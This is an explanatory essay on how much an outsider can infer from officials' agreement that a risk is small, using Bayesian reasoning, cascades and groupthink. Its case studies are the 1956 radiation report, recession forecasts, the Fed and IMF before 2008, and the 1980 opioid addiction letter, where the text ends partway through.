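# Does a consensus among decision-makers that a risk is small show that the risk is small?

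## What agreement about a risk can tell an outsider

Ministers, regulators and managers often agree that a danger is slight, as they have about food, medicines and spacecraft. The people who eat the food or fly in the spacecraft can seldom check, because they have neither the data nor the training to read it. They can see only that the decision-makers agree. How much this should reassure them depends on how such agreements come about and how often they are wrong.

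*Decision-makers* are the people with authority to act on a risk, such as ministers, regulators, central bankers and programme managers. *Experts* advise them. A *consensus* is wide agreement within a named group, even if a few members dissent. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller notes that there is plainly a scientific consensus that HIV causes AIDS, although a handful of scientists deny it. In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén would count a group as agreeing on a claim if, say, 96 per cent of its members were more than 90 per cent confident in it.

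### Evidence, belief and public statement

When an outsider hears that "everyone agrees the risk is small", the claim could be about the evidence, what the experts believe, what the decision-makers believe, or what the decision-makers say in public. These can differ more easily than the phrase suggests.

The evidence about a risk already contains judgement. In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, Miller retells the philosopher Heather Douglas's example of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Four studies used the same slides of liver tissue but classified some of them differently, and so reached different results on whether dioxin causes cancer. Douglas thinks researchers should classify borderline slides according to which error a society would rather make, as "diseased" if it mostly fears cancer and as "healthy" if it mostly fears overregulation. Two groups could therefore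 agree on every clear slide and still disagree about whether the risk is small.

Decision-makers usually learn what experts believe from a summary, which can turn "nobody has found any harm" into "there is no harm". They may then choose their public statements for other purposes, such as preventing a panic. Even among scientists, a group's joint position can differ from every member's private view. Following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, Miller treats a group's belief as a commitment by its members to let a claim stand as the group's position. They then defend the claim when they speak for the group, whether or not they believe it themselves.

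### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Two numbers determine what an outsider should conclude from a reassuring consensus. The *base rate* is how often the bad outcome occurs in comparable situations, before anyone's opinion comes into it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a reassuring consensus appears when the risk is small than when it is large. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, joins them:

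odds that the risk is small, after hearing the consensus = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the outsider exactly where the base rate had put her.

Suppose each of five judges says "small" 80 per cent of the time when a risk is small and 20 per cent of the time when it is large, so one judge's "small" has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the five judge independently, the ratios multiply, and a unanimous "small" has a ratio of 4 to the fifth power, or 1,024. If the other four copy the first, the panel has made only one judgement and the ratio is still 4. An outsider who sees only that all five said "small" cannot tell which ratio applies.

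If half of all hazards of this kind are large, the independent panel's unanimity cuts the chance that this one is large to about one in a thousand, while the copying panel's unanimity cuts it only to one in five.

The outsider seldom knows which sort of panel she is facing, and even a modest suspicion of copying greatly weakens the evidence. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the four copied, the ratio falls from 1,024 to about 18, because if all five judges are wrong, the four almost certainly copied. An open dissent weakens the evidence less. If four independent judges say "small" and one says "large", the ratio is still 64, sixteen times that of a unanimous panel in which four copied.

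Agreement among independent judges can also tell us little. Suppose five officials, who never confer, each have reason to reassure the public. Each calls a risk small 95 per cent of the time when it is small and 90 per cent of the time when it is not. All five are then only about 1.3 times as likely to say "small" when the risk is small as when it is not. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made the general point, which Miller takes up, that a second person's agreement adds weight only to the extent that the person is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Followers who believe whatever a guru says therefore add no weight to the guru's claim.

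### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, asked how often a majority vote answers a yes-or-no question correctly. If *n* voters each have a probability *p* of being right and vote independently, the chance that exactly *m* of them are right is C(*n*, *m*) × *p*^*m* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *m*), where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to pick *m* voters out of *n*. Adding these chances up for every *m* from a bare majority to *n* gives the chance that the majority is right.

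O'Leary (2013), in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*, calculates how often a majority vote is right in small groups. When each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time in a group of three and 90.1 per cent in a group of nine. When each voter is right only 30 per cent of the time, those figures fall to 21.6 and 9.9 per cent. If the available studies of a hazard all happen to mislead, every careful reader of them is more likely to be wrong than right on that question, and consulting more careful readers makes the majority even more likely to be wrong.

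The base rate matters here too. Condorcet's basic model assumes that the two answers are equally probable at the outset. O'Leary relaxes this assumption and finds that a judge who would be right 70 per cent of the time on evenly balanced questions is right only about 21 per cent of the time when he picks an answer that holds in one case out of ten. If five such judges independently agreed on that answer, the chance that it was right would rise to about 88 per cent, but it would stay at 21 per cent if four of them had copied the fifth.

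There is some evidence that pooling judgements helps in practice. O'Leary cites a 1976 experiment by Robert Libby in which the consensus judgement was correct more often than 42 of the 43 individuals, but the task had known answers. In a later survey, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller reports a long-standing doubt about Condorcet's jury theorem. It is unclear in which real cases the voters are independent and better than chance, or how anyone would tell.

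### Cascades and groupthink

Sensible people can end up copying one another's decisions. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how in 1992, in a model of what they called *informational cascades*. In the model, people decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people decided, but not the evidence those people had.

Suppose that, in this arrangement, each of the five judges has private evidence that points the right way 80 per cent of the time, and both answers are equally probable at the start. The first judge follows her evidence and says "small". If the second judge's evidence agrees, he says "small" as well; if it disagrees, the two pieces cancel and he tosses a coin. If he too says "small", the two verdicts together outweigh the third judge's own evidence, so she says "small" even if her evidence points to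 "large". Her verdict therefore adds no information, which leaves the fourth and fifth judges in the same position as she was.

When the risk is in fact large, this process produces unanimous reassurance 12 per cent of the time, whereas five independent judges would produce it about once in 3,000 times. Unanimous reassurance from a cascade is six times as likely when the risk is small as when it is large (a likelihood ratio of 6), whether the panel has five members or five hundred. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch also pointed out that a modest piece of public news can quickly reverse a cascade, because so little evidence supports it.

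The psychologist Irving Janis described *groupthink* in the early 1970s. In a close-knit group, the wish to agree can become so strong that members keep doubts to themselves, take each other's silence for agreement and pressure anyone who speaks up. Janis's best-known case was the Kennedy administration's decision to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Asking members privately might reveal many doubts in such a group, but it would reveal no hidden doubts in a cascade, because there the members believe the view they express.

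Experts may still have good reason to talk to each other. Miller objects to Goldman's test because people who argue a question through, or divide the work and rely on each other's results, can know more than the same people working in isolation. The evidence on discussion is mixed. Miller's survey describes psychological studies in which critical public discussion converges on the truth and others in which it pushes groups to extremes. Because of the second group of studies, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Miriam Solomon recommend combining members' separate judgements without any deliberation.

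### When knowledge explains the agreement

Outsiders cannot usually measure independence, so Miller asks instead what best explains the agreement. If the best explanation is that the members know the claim is true, he calls the consensus *knowledge-based*, and an outsider may believe the claim on that basis. The rival explanations are that the members were lucky, that something misled them all, or that they agreed for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true.

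Miller gives three conditions for preferring knowledge to its rivals, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Shared standards.** The members use the same evidential standards and mean the same things by their terms. Miller's counter-example is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, which on one account reached agreement partly by leaving phrases like "family planning" open to several readings.
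- **Agreeing lines of evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way, and the group is not ignoring or suppressing evidence that points elsewhere.
- **Social diversity.** The members differ in background, employer and interests, so that no shared bias or loyalty accounts for the agreement.

All this is needed because even a large and varied group can agree on a mistake. The historian and philosopher Aviezer Tucker had argued, roughly, that many different biases would hardly all push towards the same answer. Miller replies with the example of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused them. An eminent researcher had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, standard physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies were selling antacids to patients who needed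 them indefinitely. These pressures had little to do with each other, but all favoured the acid theory. The Australian doctor Barry Marshall eventually swallowed the bacteria to show that they were responsible, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

The condition philosophers dispute is diversity. Miller defends it by imagining a consensus, backed by population studies and laboratory work, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Tobacco companies turn out to have funded all the research. The evidence looks as good as before, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation for the agreement. Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher of science, answers that stricter methods of weighing evidence could serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity can interfere with those methods. Still, Miller's condition is useful to laypeople because they can find out who paid for a study much more easily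 than they can assess its methods.

Miller wrote about scientific communities. Decision-makers will often meet his conditions less well, because the members of a cabinet or a management team share an employer, a deadline, and usually the same few advisers.

### The 1956 radiation report

Miller's example of agreement for the wrong reasons comes from *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by John Beatty, a historian and philosopher of biology. It follows a panel of geneticists at the US National Academy of Sciences who had to say how much atomic radiation people could safely receive. The panel presented a common position in its part of *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, which the Academy released in June 1956. According to Dellsén, the geneticists agreed on key matters such as how much mutation a given dose would probably cause, but withheld how much they disagreed about the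 uncertainty and about the right way to calculate the results. Miller reports that Beatty found they did this because they feared physicists would claim the subject if the geneticists looked divided, and because they believed the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

The masking was partial, since the geneticists published a wide range, 5 to 150 roentgens, for the dose that would double the natural mutation rate. They disagreed more deeply about method. *Of Epistemes and Insects*, an article on the history of radiation genetics, cites panel member James Crow's recollection that the main disagreement was over whether to measure the harm of mutations by how much they reduce Darwinian fitness. Many members thought it misleading to equate fitness with human welfare. The panel compromised by using the fitness argument alongside others.

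Letters that came to light more recently show a second gap, between the panel's views and what the public read. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I* (Calabrese and Giordano, 2022) quotes four panel members who wrote in February 1960 that they had never approved the popular version of their report. *Scientific American* staff had written it, and the panel's chairman, the mathematician Warren Weaver, had approved it in a hurry without consulting the others. The Academy's press release nonetheless described the findings as the "carefully-considered judgement of more than 100 leading scientists". One of the four, the Nobel laureate Hermann Muller, objected strongly to a sentence calling observable human mutations "universally harmful".

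Calabrese and Giordano want the Academy to retract the report. Calabrese has long opposed the principle it helped to establish, that radiation does harm in proportion to dose with no safe threshold. The letters do not settle whether that principle is correct. Muller and his colleagues were complaining about wording and procedure. But the letters do show that a document can be published as the considered view of a panel that has not read it. The error they complained of overstated the danger, so a false appearance of unity doesn't come only from people who want to reassure.

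The geneticists may also have misjudged their own interests. Dellsén argues that when experts openly disagree on neighbouring questions, outsiders should trust them more on the points where they do agree. A group that agrees too easily will tend to agree about everything, so open disagreement suggests that its members don't agree to just anything. The argument works only if the disputed questions are close to the agreed one, and it rests on an assumption about how groups behave that Dellsén calls reasonable but does not test. Beatty, quoted in the blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement*, notes that experts could point to their track record instead of hiding their differences; those without a good record have more need to hide them.

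### What a disaster proves

A consensus that a risk is small can be right even if disaster follows, because an event with a one-in-a-hundred chance still happens about one time in a hundred.

Suppose officials put the yearly chance of a serious accident at some plant at 1 per cent and a critic puts it at 10 per cent. An accident in the first year is ten times as probable on the critic's figure, so it should shift an outsider's odds tenfold towards the critic. Someone who first thought the officials twenty times as likely to be right would still favour them two to one. A year without an accident shifts the odds towards the officials by a factor of only 1.1, and ten such years in a row by about 2.6. An accident is therefore stronger evidence against a low estimate than ten quiet years are for it, but neither is proof.

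Estimates of rare accidents are very hard to check. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing in safety work only where the experts understand the local causes well. They also cite a review of studies comparing how experts and lay people judge risk. Those studies showed only that the two groups answered differently, and none indicated how accurate the experts' estimates were.

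Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge past risks. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told different readers that it had ended in different ways, and asked how probable each ending would have seemed beforehand. Readers tended to rate whichever ending they had been given as more foreseeable. Because of this *hindsight bias*, warnings seem clearer after a disaster, and the people who discounted them more foolish, than they did at the time.

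Famous disasters also make a bad sample. People remember them because the reassurance failed, so a collection of them will show reassurance failing every time. Statisticians call this *selection on outcome*. It flatters dissenters too, since for every Galileo, as Miller remarks, there are hundreds of misguided contrarians whom history has forgotten. A thousand invented hazards show what such a collection leaves out:

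| | Risk really small | Risk really large |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus that it is small | 855 | 40 (false reassurance) |
| Consensus that it is serious | 45 (false alarm) | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The famous cases all come from the 40 large risks that decision-makers agreed were small. They also agreed that 855 other risks were small and were right, so the consensus failed about 4.5 per cent of the time. Since one hazard in ten was large to begin with, the consensus only cut the chance that a risk was large by about half. Decision-makers gave reassurance about 95 per cent of the small risks and 40 per cent of the large ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.4. The failure rate is low mostly because few of the hazards were large, and an outsider who knew that base rate would have put the chance of a large risk at only 10 per cent without hearing of the consensus.

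Calculating such a ratio requires a record that includes uneventful cases and false alarms as well as disasters. Such records exist for a few kinds of risk, including economic recessions.

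## Recession forecasts and the financial crisis of 2008

Economists publish growth forecasts for most large economies, and the national accounts later show how each year turned out, so researchers can count the years without a recession as well as the years with one. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, did this for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 11.7 per cent.

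Their private-sector forecasts came from Consensus Economics, a company that polls forecasters and publishes the average. If an average forecast of growth counts as a reassuring consensus, the record looks like this:

| | Growth forecast in April of the year before | Recession forecast in April of the year before | Growth forecast in October of the year itself | Recession forecast in October of the year itself | Total |
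|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recession | 1,145 | 8 | 1,120 | 33 | 1,153 |
| Recession | 148 | 5 | 35 | 118 | 153 |
| Total | 1,293 | 13 | 1,155 | 151 | 1,306 |

### How much a forecast of growth was worth

In April of the preceding year, forecasters on average expected growth in 1,145 of the 1,153 years without a recession (99.3 per cent) and in 148 of the 153 recession years (96.7 per cent). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.03, meaning that a forecast of growth was 1.03 times as likely before a year without a recession as before a recession year. The base rate of recession is 11.7 per cent, or odds of about 7.5 to 1 against. A forecast of growth raises those odds to 7.7 to 1, which lowers the chance of recession to 11.4 per cent.

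By October of the year they covered, the forecasts had become useful. Forecasters still expected growth in 97.1 per cent of years without a recession, but in only 22.9 per cent of recession years, so the ratio between the two had risen to 4.2. A forecast of growth therefore raised the odds against a recession to 32 to 1, which is a 3.0 per cent chance of recession. But three-quarters of the year was already over, so a government had little time to limit the damage.

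Forecasts of recession were rarer and more informative. Only 13 of the April forecasts were for a recession, and five of them were right. That is 38 per cent, more than three times the base rate. Thirteen is a small sample, but the October forecasts of recession were right even more often, in 118 of 151 cases (78 per cent).

The 153 recessions amount to far fewer than 153 separate tests, because 40 of them happened in 2009, during the global slump. But in each of the 70 recession years before 2008, the average forecast the previous April was also for growth. If forecasters predict growth before every recession, their forecast cannot have a likelihood ratio above 1 as evidence that no recession is coming.

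### Two forecasters with the same errors

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to governments in trouble, makes its own forecasts each April and October. An and colleagues counted its misses and false alarms too. Their counts give these ratios for a forecast of growth:

| When the forecast was made | Recessions missed by private average | Likelihood ratio | Recessions missed by IMF | Likelihood ratio |
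|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 | 1.03 | 147 | 1.03 |
| October, year before | 139 | 1.08 | 136 | 1.11 |
| April, same year | 69 | 2.2 | 72 | 2.1 |
| October, same year | 35 | 4.2 | 40 | 3.7 |

A finance minister who heard growth forecasts from both the private sector and the IMF had very little more reason to feel safe than one who heard only the first. An and colleagues found that the correlation between the two sets of errors exceeded 0.9, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If the errors had been independent, both forecasters would have missed the same recession in October only about 6 per cent of the time, or nine times in 153, and growth forecasts from both would have had a combined ratio of nearly 16.

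Such a correlation does not show that forecasters copied one another. They read the same official statistics and use similar models, and if a political crisis surprises everybody, economists who have never met will all make the same mistake. The minister's evidence is equally weak whether or not they copied. The cause of the correlation matters only if she wants better evidence, because an independent forecaster might help if the others were copying, but not if nobody could have predicted what happened.

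### What a forecast of growth means

Forecasters can reasonably reply that forecasting growth does not mean they think a recession is improbable. Suppose an economy grows by 3.5 per cent in a normal year and shrinks by 2.5 per cent in a recession. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance of recession at 12 per cent every year will publish the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is growth of 2.8 per cent. She will never forecast a recession, even though her estimate of the risk is correct. Even if she thought a recession 40 per cent likely, she would still forecast growth of 1.1 per cent.

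So the 148 misses show that an outsider could learn little from a forecast of growth, but not that forecasters believed there was no danger. Sorting forecasts only by whether they are above zero also loses information, because a forecast of 0.5 per cent is more worrying than one of 3 per cent. In April of the year before a recession, the size of the forecast added little, because forecasts for recession years averaged about 3 per cent, much like those for other years. They began to fall below the others only around the middle of that year. From then on, a reader would have learned more from how far a forecast had dropped than from whether it was still positive.

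In the United States, forecasts for 2023 erred in the other direction. In October 2022 the economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey put the chance of a recession within twelve months at 63 per cent on average. No recession came, and the economy grew by between 2.5 and 3 per cent in 2023, though a single miss does not show that 63 per cent was too high. Average growth forecasts for 2023 had stayed slightly above zero, so An and colleagues' method would have scored this false alarm as a correct forecast of growth. The episode also shows that economists will predict a recession in public when they see reasons for one, such as the steep rise in interest rates in 2022.

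### Why forecasters miss recessions

An and colleagues suggest three kinds of explanation and do not choose between them. Forecasters may lack the information to predict a recession, because data arrive late, models are poor or the causes are unpredictable. They may lack the incentive, if a wrong prediction of recession would harm their reputation more than a correct one would help it. Or they may be slow to change their minds, as the economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987.

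The best evidence for the first explanation is that forecasters also miss booms. In years of unusually strong growth, the average forecast was still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of the same year. Fear of raising a false alarm would not explain that error, but fear of standing out would, since a forecaster who stays close to the average forecast will miss big swings in both directions. The evidence from booms therefore counts against only one version of the incentive explanation.

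An and colleagues also checked whether recessions were hard to foresee because they followed currency or debt crises, which are themselves hard to foresee. Leaving those recessions out changed the results very little.

An and colleagues tested whether forecasters were slow to absorb news. A forecaster who absorbs news at once should be as likely to revise up as down next time. But when the average private forecast moved one percentage point between October and April, it tended to move another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. The figure for the IMF was 0.21. Forecasters evidently had news in April that they had not fully used. In recession years, however, An and colleagues could not detect this pattern. Forecasts fell quickly in those years, but they had started much too high. Slowness therefore seems to be a real habit, but one that explains forecast errors better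 in ordinary years than in recessions.

Asking forecasters for their private views would reveal more only if incentives are the main problem. Growth forecasts alone cannot show whether that is the case, but records of what officials said in private can help.

### What the Federal Reserve knew

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had more information than almost any private forecaster and the power to act on it. Before 2008 it employed around 500 economists and 2,500 supervisory staff, and its mandate included containing risks to the financial system. Its Federal Open Market Committee, made up of governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks, sets interest rates. The Fed publishes transcripts of the committee's meetings after five years. In *What Were They Thinking?*, Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015) used these transcripts to find out what the committee knew about the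 dangers that produced the crisis.

Those dangers began with subprime mortgages, which lenders had made in large numbers to people with weak credit. Banks bundled the loans into securities and divided each bundle into layers. The bottom layer took the first 3 per cent of any losses and the middle layer the next 15 to 20 per cent, so investors in the top layer were safe unless about a fifth of the bundle defaulted. Banks bundled the lower layers again into *collateralised debt obligations*, whose own top layers often received high credit ratings.

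Those ratings assumed that few borrowers would default at the same time. That was reasonable while house prices were rising, but when prices fell across the country, many borrowers defaulted together. The mistake was like treating the opinions of five judges who had copied one another as independent. Firms such as the insurer AIG had also sold *credit default swaps*, which insure investors against defaults, so losses that investors believed were widely spread were concentrated in those firms.

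In June 2005, the committee held its longest discussion of housing before the crisis. One staff economist, Joshua Gallin, told members that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 per cent. Another, Richard Peach, thought that ordinary economic causes could explain the prices. The members were just as divided. Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, reported that his supervisors regarded parts of the Florida market as "an accident waiting to happen". William Poole of the St. Louis Fed offered, "just for the hell of it", the hypothesis that property was too cheap.

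Some members identified risks beyond house prices. Governor Susan Bies pointed out that the share of new loans with adjustable interest rates had risen from 16 to 50 per cent in a year. She also worried that lenders were selling risky loans to investors, which left supervisors with little control over them. Governor Mark Olson wondered whether investors in mortgage securities would be "the last to recognize the risk". Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, raised the danger of new and untested credit instruments.

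Yet the meeting ended calmly. Michael Moskow of the Chicago Fed said he had found the staff's information comforting, and Minehan agreed. By the second day even Bies said she was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and plenty of capital. The members had not agreed on whether there was a housing bubble, but they agreed that the damage would be manageable if there was one. They had much less evidence on that second point.

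Bies became more worried, and in December 2006 she told the committee that many of the mortgages in these securities were much riskier than investors had noticed. Ben Bernanke, who had succeeded Alan Greenspan as chairman that year, summed up the meeting by saying that most members saw a two-track economy, in which housing and cars were weak but everything else was doing well. He added that the weak part was about 15 per cent of the economy. That is a fair way to estimate how much a slump in building would reduce output, but it leaves out how much banks and other investors had borrowed against the houses.

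Policymakers were still calm in 2007. The Inquirer's *Transcripts show Fed underestimated crisis in 2007* quotes Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, telling a meeting that year that "the panic has receded". By December the United States was in recession.

### Links the committee did not make

Fed officials had most of the relevant information but failed to connect it. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, blame the way the committee understood the economy. Members relied on macroeconomics, which deals with totals such as output, employment and inflation, so they had no ready way to trace the links from a foreclosure in Florida to a mortgage security, and from there to the banks that depended on it. They generally interpreted uncomfortable facts favourably or treated them as exceptions.

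An earlier working paper from the same research, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, used software to sort the transcripts from 2000 to 2008 by topic. The committee discussed housing, subprime lending and the new securities separately, but never connected them. Members showed surprisingly little awareness that a serious collapse was under way, even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

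The Fed's main forecasting model had the same gap. In the model, falling house prices hurt the economy chiefly by making owners feel poorer and spend less. It did not include a chain of bank failures. In September 2007 the research director, David Stockton, admitted that much of what had happened in the markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models". Members who disagreed about house prices could still be relying on the same calculation of what a fall would do.

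Golub and colleagues are less inclined to blame theory, because they found that members argued pragmatically and rarely mentioned academic work. The idea that markets price everything efficiently, which critics often blame for the crisis, never came up by name between 1996 and 2007. This conflicts with Fligstein and colleagues less than it might seem to, since people can think in macroeconomic terms without citing an economist, and the staff's forecasts brought the model into the discussions anyway. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, joked that the book containing those forecasts was the committee's thirteenth member. In the transcripts from 2005 to 2007, more than 60 per cent of references to the forecasts were supportive.

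Golub and colleagues put more weight on the committee's routines. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, which made it hard to build on someone else's worry. At a September 2005 meeting, Bies asked pertinent questions about the new market in mortgage securities, and Greenspan then asked whether to break for coffee. The committee also spent much of its time trying to present a united position on interest rates. Its members gathered news from shops and manufacturers far more often than from financial firms.

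The Fed's senior bank supervision staff took part in only four of the committee's meetings between 1996 and 2007, two of them at the very end of 2007. In March 2008 Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, said it was great to see some of them at the table and suggested inviting them more often, as Golub and colleagues recount in a VoxEU summary of their work.

Officials had also seen a smaller version of the crisis. In September 1998 the Fed arranged for a group of banks to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed enormous sums to bet on small price differences. The New York Fed's president, William McDonough, warned that its collapse could have caused chaos in markets worldwide. Meyer called it "an important episode for us to study" and complained that reporters had known more about the fund than he did. After one follow-up call, the committee mentioned the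 episode only twice from 1999 to 2006, both times in passing.

The Fed's later success in 2001 may have done more to shape its thinking. After the bubble in internet shares burst, the Fed cut interest rates and the recession was mild. Greenspan and Bernanke concluded that a central bank should generally clean up after a bubble rather than try to burst it. That made the danger from housing look smaller, because anyone estimating the damage assumed that the Fed could contain it. But 2001 was a poor test of that assumption, because investors in internet shares had borrowed far less than the banks that held mortgages.

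Golub and colleagues found no evidence that bankers had corrupted the officials, but they acknowledge that public transcripts would be unlikely to contain such evidence. A subtler sympathy between regulators and banks is still possible but very hard to prove.

The committee met to set interest rates, so a low count of words like "subprime" in the transcripts partly reflects the agenda. Hindsight also makes Bies's warnings easier to notice than the many worries that came to nothing. Golub and colleagues allow for some of this. They claim only that an institution with the Fed's mandate and staff should have studied the risk more, not that it could have predicted or prevented the crisis.

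### The IMF and Rajan's warning

The IMF was supposed to give its members a second opinion on their economies. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), its Independent Evaluation Office examined what the IMF had told members between 2004 and 2007. The evaluators asked whether the IMF had noticed the weaknesses that made a crisis possible and warned the countries concerned, but did not blame it for failing to predict the crisis.

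The IMF mostly did not warn of the crisis. As late as April 2007, its main forecast was that world growth would stay strong. Its separate report on financial stability listed many of the relevant dangers over the years, but in general terms and without estimating their scale. The IMF praised American regulators for leaving banks free to innovate and recommended the approach to other rich countries. In 2007 its staff called Iceland's prospects "enviable", although the country's banks had grown in four years from about the size of its annual output to almost ten times that. A member of the IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member governments, objected that Iceland was behaving like a hedge fund.

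IMF staff largely relied on the American and British authorities to judge whether those countries' banks were safe. They assumed that the officials had better data, and some were in awe of their expertise. When the Fed and the IMF both called American banks sound, the IMF's view therefore added little independent evidence. From 2004 to 2007, the US government refused a full IMF review of its financial system. Such a review might not have helped, since Britain agreed to a follow-up review in 2006 and IMF staff concluded that British banks were among the strongest in the advanced world.

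The public message also left out considerable doubt within the IMF. In 2006 the IMF's financial stability report concluded that new financial products were making banks more resilient. Most of the staff who reviewed it were unconvinced, as were the IMF's managers and many members of its board. One board member had warned in spring 2005 that the favourable outlook described only "the calm before the storm". The published optimism came partly from how the IMF drafted its documents, because other departments usually commented when a report was nearly finished and its authors had settled on a view.

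IMF staff told the evaluators that a strong contrary opinion could "ruin one's career", and that they doubted managers would support them against a powerful government. They found it easier to be blunt with smaller countries. Swiss officials, for instance, received and welcomed frank warnings about their two largest banks. Outsiders have a reason to discount the IMF's reassurances about its biggest members, because staff would have found it hard to warn of a risk instead.

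The IMF did better where it routinely looked for trouble. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, it began to screen emerging economies regularly for signs of weakness. In the September 2007 round, it rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF loan programme as moderately or highly vulnerable. That result is less impressive if many other economies got the same rating and came to no harm. Some senior staff and board members had proposed including rich countries as early as 2003 or 2004, but others thought it would be uncomfortable to tell those governments that they were on the list. When staff later applied a new version of the exercise to data from 2006, it flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland, but they had designed that version after the crisis.

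Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's own chief economist, gave the clearest warning in August 2005, at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that new financial products could leave countries more exposed to turmoil, even though they had spread risk more widely. He said fund managers had growing incentives to take risks, and low interest rates made this worse. He warned that if confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another and a full-blown shortage of cash could follow, which is close to what happened two years later.

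The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated the argument elsewhere, but it did not affect the IMF's research plans or main publications. When the Independent Evaluation Office asked why, most people said that colleagues had thought the danger improbable because they saw financial markets as inherently stable. Others said that some departments resented Rajan for taking the lead on a subject they considered their own.

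Rajan had also called the danger improbable, but he had urged officials to prepare for a downturn that would be very costly if it happened. He could have agreed with his colleagues that a crisis was unlikely in any given year and still disagreed with them about what to do. "The risk is small" can mean that something will probably not happen or that it would not matter much if it did. The IMF treated the low probability of a crisis as if it showed that a crisis would not matter much.

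### The staff's reply

In January 2011 the IMF's staff accepted the evaluators' main finding and most of their recommendations, but disputed the diagnosis of groupthink, which they called "as much a description as an explanation". In their view, staff had considered the contrary arguments, weighed them against the much larger body of mainstream evidence and judged wrongly. They had mentioned many of the weaknesses in the United States and Britain but underestimated how dangerous these were.

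The Fed transcripts suggest that members talked themselves out of their doubts after airing them in front of colleagues. At the IMF, though, remarks about ruined careers point to real pressure not to voice doubts. Those remarks come from interviews after the crisis, when it was more comfortable to say one had been afraid to speak than to admit having been wrong, so they may overstate how many people privately recognized the risk. Within the same institution, some people could have been sincerely persuaded while others kept quiet out of fear.

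The staff also thought that the evaluators had dismissed the lack of data too easily. Nobody outside the banks could see their off-balance-sheet exposures, which might have shown whether the new securities were spreading risk or concentrating it. The evaluators had already argued that the IMF ignored or misread much of the data it did have, including the growth of credit and household debt, and that missing data had not stopped it from praising the banks.

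On diversity, the staff pointed out that financial experts from many countries and backgrounds had also missed the crisis, which is a fair warning against expecting too much from a more varied staff. They also noted that the few people whom the evaluators credited with foresight were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. This point is weaker, because the evaluators drew most of their examples from a field full of people with such doctorates, most of whom did not foresee the crisis.

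The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of warning about large economies. The staff's best objection was that this would lead to false alarms. They feared that officials would list every conceivable risk in every report, until governments stopped listening. The IMF's record on recessions suggests that there was room for more warnings. In forecasts made in April of the year before, it predicted 14 recessions that did not happen and missed 147 that did. But if the IMF issued a warning every year, whatever the danger, governments would learn no more from it than they had from forecasts of growth.

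## Opioid painkillers and the claim that addiction was rare

Over more than thirty years, hundreds of papers cited the same five-sentence letter as evidence that patients seldom become addicted to opioids, the family of drugs that includes morphine and oxycodone. Many regulators, professional bodies and prescribing doctors came to accept the claim.

### The letter of 1980

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. The two Boston researchers had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic, as doctors then called opioids. They found four "reasonably well documented" cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, and considered only one major. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no such history.

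People still misreport these facts. California Healthline's *How One Letter To The Editor Helped Shape The Course* repeats a newspaper story that misstates the number of patients as 11,822. Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* omits a sentence from the letter and gives half the correct number of cases.

Four cases in 11,882 patients is about one in 3,000. The 11,882 included anyone who received at least one dose, and a case of addiction counted only if hospital staff noticed and recorded it. The letter gives no doses, length of treatment or follow-up after discharge. According to Skeptic magazine, very few of the patients received the drugs for more than five days, and none took any home. David Juurlink, who studies drug safety at the University of Toronto, told CBS News that hospital databases were so limited in 1980 that there could have been more cases, including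 some discovered after patients had left.

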